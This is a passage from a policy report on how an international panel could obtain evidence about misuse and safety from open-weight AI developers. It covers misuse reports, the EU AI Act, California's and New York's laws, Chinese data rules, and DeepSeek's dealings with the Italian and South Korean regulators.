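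An earlier edition, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), linked an apparent Chinese surveillance operation to OpenAI's models and those of another American laboratory. The New York Times reported at the time that OpenAI's investigators believed the tool was based on Llama. Not all such groups prefer open weights. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to criticise American technology policy. OpenAI could not determine why they had not used Chinese models.

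Child-protection bodies found some of the most serious harm, although it involved open-weight image generators rather than the four companies' language models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported in October 2023 that offenders were using Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download, to create child sexual abuse images on their own computers. In a Wisconsin case from 2024, US prosecutors alleged that a man had made thousands of such images with the same model. The first report came from Instagram, a social network owned by Meta, rather than from the image model's developer. Instagram reported his account to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children after he sent some of the images to others, and the centre alerted the police.

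In all these cases, the misuse was discovered after it had reached something outside the model, such as a victim's computer, a social network or another company's service. Someone who used a downloaded model to plan a biological attack might leave no such trace until very late. Known cases therefore probably overrepresent fraud, hacking and propaganda, and a panel should not treat the absence of recorded biological misuse as strong evidence that it is not happening.

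### Why a developer might prefer not to look

When a closed developer finds misuse, it can usually ban the accounts and improve its filters. Reporting these actions earns it credibility with governments and customers. An open-weight developer that investigates downloaded copies pays for similar work but can do little with the results beyond warning potential victims or training the next model differently.

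Reporting the misuse would also help people who want to restrict open releases. The evidence might hurt the developer's business and help closed competitors, which could present their control over access as safer. In the cost model, this would mostly raise N, the political cost at home, or L if victims sued. A developer can avoid both most easily by not collecting the evidence.

Unlike the managers in Dye's explanation of silence, a developer can choose whether to have any information. If it has none, it can honestly tell a panel that it knows of no serious misuse, and the panel may learn nothing from the answer. It would be better for the panel to ask what the developer did to find misuse, including how many investigators it employs and whether they search outside its own service.

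Closed developers have their own reasons to select cases. Anthropic's September report covers distillation by rivals along with fraud and espionage, and some accounts in OpenAI's June report were connected to a network that spread false claims about OpenAI. OpenAI also presents its work as a defence of "democratic AI" against authoritarian governments. These interests don't make the cases false, and OpenAI supports many with matching posts that others can examine. But a panel that relied on these reports would learn mainly about misuse that two American companies could see and wanted to publicise.

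An open-weight developer could also gain from reporting if the evidence showed that serious harm was rare. Some published findings are reassuring. In a report on late 2025, Google said it had not yet seen state-backed hackers or influence operations achieve breakthrough capabilities with AI. OpenAI placed the two Chinese campaigns against American technology policy in the lowest of six impact categories because hardly anyone had engaged with their posts. Meta found that several people who tried to misuse its assistant lacked basic technical skills.

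*AI openness* recommends judging an open release by the risk it adds beyond that of existing closed models or search engines. A record of people using Qwen or Mistral models to write the same crude phishing emails that others write with ChatGPT would suggest that the added risk was small. A developer with such a record would be mistaken to withhold it, because it would be a good argument against new restrictions.

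This counterargument is fairly persuasive for common abuses such as spam, because a large sample of first-party logs would provide some evidence about ordinary users. It is much weaker for rare and severe abuses. The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report obtained more than 300,000 national identity records from one government authority in North Africa, but that theft would hardly register in a rate per 10,000 requests. Critics could also reply that a low rate on a filtered service proves little about copies without filters, as the invented example illustrates.

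### Whom else a panel could ask

A panel that wants to know about misuse of open-weight models should not start and finish with their developers. Several others hold part of the evidence:

- Cloud companies know how much customers use each model and how many accounts they have closed for abuse. They could share totals without revealing anyone's prompts. (Some can also cut off access to a model, which gives them influence over its developer.)
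- Hugging Face can count downloads, including those of modified versions advertised as having no refusals. A download does not show what someone did with the model, and one downloaded copy can serve thousands of people.
- Social networks, banks and security companies see the results of misuse. Meta exchanges information about fraud with more than 95 partners, but its investigators often cannot tell which model produced a fake image or message.
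- Child-protection bodies and the police can sometimes identify the model, because a seized computer may contain the weights and the user's prompts.
- Closed developers can look in their logs for people who mention running an open-weight model elsewhere, as OpenAI did. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that more of the groups it disrupted were using several models.

The Panel also points to public incident databases maintained by the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. These are easy to search, but they can include only incidents that have become known, so they are also biased towards visible harm.

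Adding up these sources would not produce a reliable rate, since the same case may appear in several of them and each misses different things. A panel could still learn a lot by asking every holder to record, for each case, which model someone used, where it ran and how the investigators knew. Investigators often leave out the model. For example, Meta removed a network of more than 500,000 accounts and pages for gift-card fraud. The network relied on AI-generated images, but Meta's description of the case does not name the model that made them. The Panel notes that AI companies also lack a common standard for analysing patterns of use while protecting privacy, which makes their figures hard to compare.

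Developers would still have to supply the basic numbers for their own services, such as total requests, abuse reports received and accounts banned. Mistral's statistics on abuse reports would be an easy place to start, because the company says it already compiles them in anonymous form. Rivals could learn little from them, so the competitive cost K would be close to zero. The statistics would not cover what happens on private machines, but a panel could compare them with reports from cloud companies and the police.

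## Which laws oblige open-weight developers to hand over evidence

Governments can demand some of the evidence that an international panel can only request. Laws in the European Union, California, New York and China require AI developers to report on their models or services. None of these laws names an international panel as a recipient, so a panel sees the evidence only if a developer or regulator publishes or shares it.

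| Law | Developers covered | Main recipient | Treatment of open weights | What a panel could read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general duties | Anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market | AI Office | Partial exemption | Summaries of training content |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Providers of the most capable models | AI Office | No exemption | Any risk reports that developers publish in summary |
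| California's SB 53 | Developers that train very large models | California Office of Emergency Services | No exemption | Safety frameworks, release reports and, from 2027, annual incident totals |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large developers of similar models | Department of Financial Services | No exemption | Safety frameworks and the state's annual reports |
| China's generative AI rules | Companies that offer AI services to the public in China | Cyberspace Administration of China | Duties attach to the service, not the weights | A list of approved services |

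### The AI Act and its open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, like those behind chatbots. It applies to any provider that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Commission's guidelines treat posting weights in a public repository as placing a model on the market, so DeepSeek and Alibaba cannot avoid the Act just by having no European office.

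Article 53 gives providers four main duties:

- They must keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It covers the model's design, the computing power used in training, and where the data came from and how the provider filtered it.
- They must tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do.
- They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
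- They must publish a summary of the training content.

Open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties, but their developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* confirms that the summary requirement applies to them. According to the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, an open release already makes a model fairly transparent but does not necessarily reveal much about its training data.

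The exemption still covers useful evidence about the training data, because the technical documentation would describe how a developer filtered its sources. Filtering matters for biological hazards, and the public summary need not include it. An exempt developer doesn't have to write this documentation, and one that hasn't can truthfully tell a panel that it doesn't exist.

The exemption applies to each model separately, so a company that sells both open and closed models in Europe must still document the closed ones. Mistral, for example, can use the exemption for an open model but not for the closed Mistral Medium 3.

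### Which licences qualify

To qualify for the open-source exemption in the EU AI Act, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission said that a licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it imposes extra conditions on companies with many users. Narrow restrictions meant to protect public safety may be acceptable.

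Under the guidelines, Meta's Llama licences do not qualify for the exemption because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission from Meta. The research licence that Mistral used for Mistral Large 2 in 2024 does not qualify either, because it ruled out commercial use. The MIT licence of DeepSeek-R1 and the Apache licence of Alibaba's Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 have no such restrictions. The guidelines do not bind the EU's courts, which could read the exemption more generously or more strictly.

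Meta and DeepSeek both publish weights, but the licence test gives Meta less legal relief than DeepSeek because it depends only on how freely people may use a model.

### Why the exemption ends for the most capable models

The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is

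training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, the computer performs about two operations per active parameter to process the text and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. The table applies the formula to three older open-weight models, using their developers' published figures.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of the EU's 10^25 threshold | Share of California's 10^26 threshold |
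|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% | 38% |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 48% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% | 3% |

These estimates leave out later stages of training and any computing power used to generate synthetic data, both of which the Commission counts. Newer models may well exceed the EU's threshold. But an outsider can apply the formula only if the developer has disclosed the number of training tokens, and a developer that wants to stay below the threshold has a reason not to disclose it.

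DeepSeek-V3 was among the best open models of its time but fell well below the threshold, because only a small part of the model is active at once. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risks, based on its abilities, number of users and other factors. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose such risks.

Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, including by trying to defeat their safeguards, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect their models against theft. One reason the recitals give for applying these duties to open models is that the provider may find it harder to take the necessary measures after release.

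The exemption gives Meta little reason to publish the weights of its strongest models. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had not decided whether to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 when it released the model in September 2026. If the model counts as a systemic risk, Meta owes the AI Office the same evidence whether or not it opens the weights.

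### Mistral signed the Code of Practice and Meta refused

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but providers must meet the duties either way. The Commission said it would focus on whether signatories followed the Code, and that other providers might receive more requests for information because they would have to show compliance in another way.

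Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all three chapters of the Code, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the first list of signatories, which the Commission published in August 2025.

That chapter requires the document of most interest to a panel, a report that a signatory must give the AI Office before releasing a systemic-risk model. The report covers the signatory's evaluations, its safeguards and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. Outsiders cannot work out those reasons from the weights. The signatory must publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risk, and may remove sensitive details.

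Signing the Code could make a developer more willing to help a panel, because the developer will already have written most of what the panel would ask for. It also removes much of the doubt about whether such evidence exists. If Mistral releases a systemic-risk model and declines to show a panel any part of its report, the panel still knows the report exists. The panel can't be sure of that with Meta, which hasn't signed the Code, although Meta must still keep the records the Act requires.

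### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, get access to a model to test it, require changes, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Meta's 2025 revenue was about $201 billion, so its maximum fine would be around $6 billion.

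The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act shortly before these powers took effect. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment but rolled back nothing already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* on the website euaiact.com. It left the duties of model providers in place and extended the AI Office's reach. The Commission now directly supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and AI built into very large online platforms. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that this includes AI features in Facebook and Instagram. Meta therefore answers to the AI Office for both its assistant and the model it runs on.

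The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties. More than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, they included developers that had not published a summary of their training content or had ignored earlier, informal questions.

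Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the Commission had also asked some advanced developers how they prevented theft of their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. She did not name the recipients, and neither Meta nor Mistral immediately replied when Euractiv asked. The questions about theft and monitoring suit closed models better, because an open-weight developer can answer them only for its unreleased models and its own services.

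Virkkunen added that not every provider had received a request, because the Commission was already in close contact with some. A developer that received no formal request may therefore be cooperating well. In March, before the AI Office could compel answers, an official there said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming while larger ones hesitated to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). This suggests that size affects cooperation, perhaps as much as openness does.

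In September a Commission spokesman said the EU could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). So the best-known follow-up questions have gone to closed developers, probably because their agents caused the incidents.

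It is doubtful that the AI Office can check the answers. Only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before the new powers began, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Several organisations and researchers complained in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Test results would be easier to verify for open-weight models, since the AI Office could repeat many tests without asking for access, but the weights would not help it check how much computing power the developer had used.

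### How the EU's own scientific panel can obtain evidence

The EU has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to support enforcement of the AI Act. The Commission announced their names on 1 June 2026, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel. At least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. The panel first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

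This panel has a route to company evidence that the UN Panel lacks. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. The panel takes on a task, such as advising whether a model carries systemic risk. The Commission, after consulting the panel's chair, may appoint a rapporteur to lead the work and two contributors.
2. The rapporteur drafts a request for information from a provider. It must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request asks for no more than the task needs.
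3. At least one third of the panel's members authorise the request. With 60 members, that means 20.
4. The AI Office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. It has two weeks, but the period starts only once it considers the request complete.
5. If the AI Office agrees, it may prepare a formal demand, which the Commission sends to the provider. A provider that ignores the demand or answers falsely risks a fine.
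6. The rapporteur promises to use the information only for the stated purpose and describes how to keep it confidential. The AI Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security risk.
7. The rapporteur and contributors read the information through a secure system for a limited time.

The fifth step matters most because the provider must answer a public authority that can fine it. In the cost model, P, the penalty avoided by sharing, therefore no longer depends on whether a customer or government cares about the panel's opinion. The secure system and small number of readers also keep c, the chance of a leak, low.

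The panel still does not control the process, because the AI Office can turn down a request. Even when the Office agrees, only three of the 60 experts see the answer, so most of those who voted for the request have to rely on their colleagues' account. The two-week limit applies to the AI Office's decision, not the provider's reply, so the whole procedure could take much longer. The panel does not appear to have announced any use of the procedure.

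The panel can also issue a "qualified alert" if a majority of its members suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that an alert can lead the Commission to classify a model as a systemic risk. An open-weight model like DeepSeek-V3 could therefore lose its exemption even though it is below the computing threshold, and its developer would then have to give the AI Office evaluations and incident reports.

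The EU could pass little of this evidence to the UN. Members of the EU panel sign a declaration of confidentiality, so an expert who sat on both panels could not share the EU panel's documents with the UN Panel. The AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries under suitable agreements, but the UN Panel is not a regulator.

The UN Panel could cite the EU panel's published opinions, but these omit trade secrets, confidential business information and anything that would harm the "strategic interests of the Union". The UN Panel would therefore learn the European experts' conclusions but often not their reasons. It also has different questions, such as how AI affects individuals worldwide in the long term, while a request under the procedure must serve enforcement of the AI Act.

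A new institution might eventually have better access. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. If governments wanted that body to see company records, they would have to provide for it in their own laws.

### California and New York

The main American disclosure duties come from state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties.

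Every developer covered by SB 53 must publish a short report when it releases a new model of this size. The larger companies must also summarise the results of their catastrophic risk assessments in that report, and publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage these risks. The law defines catastrophic risks as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

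Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, and larger developers regularly send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These documents are exempt from the state's public records law. The office may pass them to other state bodies and the federal government, but the law does not mention international organisations. From 2027 the office must publish an annual report of anonymised incident totals, which a panel could use.

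New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Legislators brought it closer to SB 53 before it became final, so it covers similar companies and also requires them to publish safety frameworks. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will supervise developers and publish annual reports.

Neither law exempts open weights. SB 53 counts making a model available for others to modify or copy as deployment, which covers releasing its weights. It also suits open models better than the EU's questions about theft do, because it requires developers to explain how they protect *unreleased* weights. In practice, though, openness limits incident reporting, because developers may never hear about incidents involving downloaded copies and so cannot report them.

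Whether a law applies depends more on its thresholds than on whether a model's weights are open. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 38% of the computing power needed to trigger SB 53, and the older DeepSeek and Alibaba models in the table fell far short of that threshold. Meta has ample revenue to count as a large developer and may have crossed the computing threshold with a newer model. DeepSeek publishes neither its revenue nor regular accounts. Even if it qualified, California would struggle to enforce a penalty against a company in Hangzhou.

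The penalties are also small for a large company. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones. President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, so a developer may doubt how long the duties will last. In Meta's case, the laws are probably more useful because they turn its safety framework into a public promise. A panel can compare the framework with what Meta later reports about a release, and California can penalise Meta for failing to follow the framework.

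### What Chinese developers must show their regulator

China regulates generative AI services under interim measures in force since August 2023. A company whose service is open to the public in China and could influence public opinion must complete a safety assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Running a chatbot triggers this duty, but publishing model weights alone does not clearly do so. DeepSeek and Alibaba both run chatbots, so the duty applies to them even though they release open-weight models.

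During an inspection, the company must explain the source, size and type of its training data, its rules for labelling data, and how its algorithms work. It must also give officials the technical help they need. In principle, the CAC can therefore ask DeepSeek for much of what the open-source exemption lets a provider in Europe leave undocumented.

A national standard describes the tests for the safety assessment. Companies need a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The model should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought not to answer, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. Inspectors also look for illegal content in samples of the training data.

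A panel would learn less from these records than their volume suggests. Many of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination or commercial wrongdoing, and the tests mostly measure what a model says to ordinary users. A high score does not show whether the model could help an expert build a weapon, or whether it would still refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning. If DeepSeek has studied those dangers, the results are probably in other files.

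The CAC publishes the names of approved services and the companies behind them, but not the assessments. The measures require officials to protect trade secrets and state secrets. They give foreign scientists no way to request an assessment, and a Chinese expert on an international panel would have no right to one either.

### Chinese limits on sending evidence abroad

Other Chinese laws could prevent a willing developer from helping a panel. Which one applies depends on the evidence:

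- Misuse logs contain personal information. A company generally needs CAC approval before it sends abroad the data of more than a million people in a year, or sensitive data about more than 10,000. Below those numbers, it may still need a standard contract or certification.
- Training data could include "important data", the legal term for data that might endanger national security or the public interest if it leaked. The company needs CAC approval to export any amount of it. Rules from 2024 eased this burden by letting companies assume that data is not important unless the authorities have said so.
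- Results of cyber evaluations may include software flaws that nobody has yet fixed. Rules from 2021 forbid giving undisclosed flaws to foreign organisations or individuals other than the maker of the product.
- Any of this material could become a state secret if the authorities considered it relevant to national security, and passing state secrets abroad is a serious crime.

Anonymous totals, such as the number of accounts banned for fraud, and general descriptions of tests avoid most of these problems. But the definition of a state secret is broad and officials can interpret it after the fact, so a cautious company might ask permission before sharing even harmless figures. In the cost model, N can include criminal punishment as well as official displeasure.

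China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. This ban might cover an AI Office demand backed by fines, but the UN Panel is neither a court nor an enforcement body. A Chinese developer could therefore be freer, at least on paper, to answer a voluntary question from the UN than a compulsory one from the EU.

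The Chinese government lets these companies publish model weights, which are far more useful to foreign competitors than most safety records, so it doesn't seem to object to all technical disclosure. But Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that Beijing might come to disapprove of open releases for strategic reasons. A company whose main publishing strategy depends on official tolerance has good reason not to risk losing it by sending additional evidence abroad.

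### Whether open-weight developers are far from regulators

Legal exemption, foreign location and political protection can each distance open-weight developers from regulators, but they do not affect the same companies. People sometimes attribute these developers' silence to their distance from regulators, which treats the three as a single cause.

Publishing weights brings only a narrow legal exemption. The EU grants it to general-purpose models with suitable licences and no systemic risk, but their developers must still meet the duties on copyright and training summaries. SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no similar exemption. In China, a developer that offers a chatbot comes under the CAC's supervision whether or not it publishes its weights.

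Being based outside the EU matters more, and it affects closed developers too. OpenAI and Meta are both foreign companies, but they have large European businesses, so the Commission has customers and revenue to act against. DeepSeek has much less to lose there. The open-source exemption also makes DeepSeek slightly harder to reach, because a provider outside the EU normally has to appoint a representative inside it, but the provider of an exempt model does not. With no representative to contact, the AI Office may have to send its questions to Hangzhou, and it may not get a reply.

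Political protection is harder to measure. In late 2023, after Mistral had lobbied against strict rules, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for models like Mistral's with self-regulation, but the final Act kept binding duties. Özcan and colleagues link Mistral's open releases to France's wish for independence in AI, so the French government would probably be uneasy about a heavy fine on the company. The Trump administration has repeatedly threatened trade measures against countries whose digital rules burden American companies, which could make the Commission hesitate to fine Meta.

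Mistral nevertheless has its headquarters in the EU, sells closed models that the exemption does not cover, and has signed the whole Code of Practice. The AI Office can demand its records without conflicting with foreign secrecy laws, and three members of the EU's scientific panel could read them. Somebody with scientific expertise can therefore see evidence that the public cannot, even if Mistral shares little with outsiders.

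DeepSeek also has a regulator that can obtain evidence from it. The CAC can inspect its training data, question its engineers and stop its chatbot from operating in China. European regulators have much weaker means, such as trying to block DeepSeek's app. But the CAC shares almost nothing with foreigners and can punish DeepSeek for sharing evidence with them. Stronger Chinese supervision could therefore produce more evidence about DeepSeek's models without making any of it available to an international panel.

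## What pressure remains once weights have been downloaded

Without a disclosure law, governments and business partners can also pressure a developer by making its model harder to use. This threat works much better against closed developers than against open-weight ones.

### Why nobody can bargain over downloaded copies

Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) describes how OpenAI responded with clearer privacy notices and a way for users to keep their conversations out of training, and the authority lifted the ban within weeks. OpenAI had lost access to Italian users, which the authority could restore, so both had a reason to settle.

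Once weights have been downloaded, there is much less to bargain over, because the developer cannot switch off other people's copies even if it wants to comply. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released a model called WizardLM-2 before completing a required safety test. They quickly took the weights down, but other people had already copied and reposted them. A licence doesn't solve the problem either. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were put to Chinese military use although their licence prohibited it.

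An invented example shows how this affects P, the expected penalty that a developer avoids by sharing evidence. Suppose that use of a model in one country generates 10 units of income a month, and that refusing to share evidence carries a 50% chance of a three-month suspension. A closed developer that receives all the income would expect to lose

0.5 × 3 × 10 = 15 units

An open-weight developer whose own service handles 20% of use receives 2 units a month, so it would expect to lose only 3 units. If sharing the evidence costs either developer 5 units, only the closed developer has enough reason to share it.

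Timing weakens the threat further, because a developer has the least to lose once its model is published. Before the release, it still hopes to gain users and attention, and a delay could deprive it of both. By the time a panel asks for evidence about a published model, the developer already has them.

However, suspending a closed model also hurts the people and businesses that depend on it, which may make a government reluctant to act. Users can often find an open-weight model elsewhere, so restricting its developer's app is politically easier but achieves less.

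### The chokepoints that remain

Six deployment chokepoints remain after a weight release. Most affect the developer's business or future models rather than the copies people already have.

| Chokepoint | Who controls it | Who loses if it closes | Has anyone used it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| App stores | Apple and Google, sometimes at a government's request | The developer and people who want the app | Yes, in South Korea in 2025 |
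| First-party services | The developer, subject to regulators' orders | The developer and its users | Yes, in Italy in 2025, with limited effect |
| Hosting platforms | Companies such as Hugging Face, and Alibaba through ModelScope | People looking for models, and developers that want wide adoption | Occasionally, to remove harmful models |
| Cloud marketplaces | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba and others | Business customers, and developers that earn fees there | No well-known case over missing evidence |
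| Public procurement | Governments | Public bodies, their suppliers, and developers that sell to them | Yes, many times against DeepSeek |
| The next release | The developer, sometimes under legal or commercial pressure | The developer and people waiting for the model | Developers have delayed their own releases |

Governments can't always get an app removed from the app stores, because Apple and Google may refuse. In May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app from German stores or bring its data handling into line with EU law. DeepSeek did neither, and on 27 June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. The notices were not binding, and the app was still in both German stores in January 2026, according to Christakis and Raj.

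Outsiders have the most leverage over a developer's next model, because nobody outside the company has its weights yet. OpenAI delayed its gpt-oss models in 2025, citing safety concerns, but made that decision itself. A developer that waits may lose users to a competitor that releases sooner. Özcan and colleagues compare Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with DeepSeek's updated R1, an open-weight model. Anthropic kept Opus 4 closed and flagged it as potentially helpful for building weapons of mass destruction, while R1 scored higher on general benchmarks in July 2025. Those benchmarks did not measure the dangers Anthropic flagged, so the two models may have posed different risks. Even so, the comparison suggests that pressure on one developer's next model may do little to stop similar abilities from becoming available elsewhere.

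### Italy asked questions and got almost no answers

On 28 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked two DeepSeek companies what personal data they collected, where it came from, why they used it, and whether they stored it in China. It also asked what information DeepSeek used to train its system, according to its press release (Garante privacy, *IA*, 2025). The companies had 20 days to answer.

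The companies replied the next day. According to the order that followed, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), they said that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from Italian stores, and that EU data protection law did not apply to them. The Garante found that the website still worked for people who had already registered. On 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and opened an investigation. Its announcement, Garante privacy's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), called the reply "entirely unsatisfactory".

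The Garante therefore learned little beyond DeepSeek's legal position. It took the location of the servers from the company's privacy policy, and the order records no answer to the question about training data. DeepSeek left the Italian app stores without explaining how it handled data.

The block did not fully work either. It was still in force a year later, but people in Italy could reach the chatbot. Italy's competition authority, AGCM (2025), recorded its own conversations with the chatbot on 10 December 2025.

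The AGCM had opened a separate case on 2 April 2025 because DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its answers could be false. This time the company cooperated, though slowly. It asked to see the case file in August, attended a hearing on 16 September and answered the authority's questions on 22 September, nearly six months after receiving them. It promised technical work to reduce false answers. It also promised warnings and terms of use in Italian, which would be the first national version of its site.

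On 16 December the AGCM made these promises binding and closed the case without finding a violation. DeepSeek had 90 days to carry them out and risked a fine of up to €10 million if it did not. The AGCM was regulating the Italian text of a service that another Italian authority had ordered to stop handling Italians' data.

In the competition case, DeepSeek also said that it trained its models on several publicly available online datasets rather than a single source. A panel could do very little with this statement because it doesn't identify any of the datasets.

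### South Korea obtained changes and published what it found

DeepSeek launched its app in South Korea on 15 January 2025. Soon afterwards, the country's Personal Information Protection Commission sent the company questions about its data practices, using email because DeepSeek had no local representative. DeepSeek acknowledged that it had not considered Korean legal requirements when it launched its service worldwide.

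On 15 February, DeepSeek withdrew the app from the Korean versions of Apple's and Google's stores at the PIPC's recommendation. Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025) described this as a pause while the company worked with the authorities. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the web service stayed open, as Apostol reported in *DeepSeek Apps Suspended in South Korea Until They Comply*.

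Over the next two months, DeepSeek appointed a local representative, let users keep their prompts out of training, and submitted a privacy policy in Korean. The PIPC published its findings on 24 April. *South Korea says DeepSeek transferred user data, prompts without consent* (Lee and Yim, 2025) reported that DeepSeek had sent user information and prompts abroad without permission, including to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a company in the same group as TikTok. DeepSeek said it used the company's services for security and to improve the app. The PIPC considered it unnecessary to send the full text of prompts, and DeepSeek had stopped doing so on 10 April.

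The inquiry also corrected a misleading claim in DeepSeek's privacy policy. The policy said that the company collected users' typing patterns, which had alarmed several governments. DeepSeek told the PIPC that it had written this before deciding what to collect and had never gathered such data. A government that read only the policy would have thought DeepSeek collected more data than the company says it did.

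DeepSeek's app returned to South Korean stores on 28 April, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension* (2025). Christakis and Raj write that DeepSeek accepted the PIPC's recommendations, but Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes the acceptance as partial. The PIPC required a compliance report within 60 days and planned inspections at least twice a year. In January 2026, Christakis and Raj still judged DeepSeek's response in South Korea adequate, with some qualifications.

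Neither country's action covered the weights. People could keep downloading R1 throughout, and DeepSeek published the weights of an updated V3 on 24 March, during the Korean suspension. The PIPC obtained useful information about the app, and a panel can read its findings because the PIPC chose to publish them. It did not publish internal evaluations, records of misuse or a description of the data used to build the original models.

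### Why the two cases ended differently

DeepSeek seems to have cared more about its service in South Korea than in Italy. In March 2025, the PIPC's chairman, Ko Hak-soo, said the company considered the Korean market important and had promised to try to comply with the law, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek intends to comply with domestic laws* (2025). In Italy, DeepSeek offered its consumer services for free, did not advertise, and had no office.

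Christakis and Raj also credit the PIPC's reputation for tough enforcement. In an earlier case involving the payment service Kakao Pay, it had ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. They add that South Korea has stricter rules on local representatives than the EU. In March 2025, DeepSeek gave Korean users a way to keep their prompts out of training, but the European version of the service still had no such option in January 2026. The technology already existed, so the difference was probably a matter of priorities, which supports their view that DeepSeek chose where to cooperate.

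Other explanations are possible. DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 employees when regulators in a dozen countries contacted it, and Italy ordered its block only two days after sending questions, whereas the PIPC negotiated for weeks. DeepSeek's later cooperation with the AGCM suggests that it had found lawyers and learned to deal with foreign regulators, or that it objected less to the AGCM's requests.

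How much a request demands of a developer affects whether it complies. On 21 May 2025, Greece's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to appoint a representative in the EU. DeepSeek had ignored this requirement for months, but within a week it appointed a firm in Vienna, which cost little and revealed nothing about its models.

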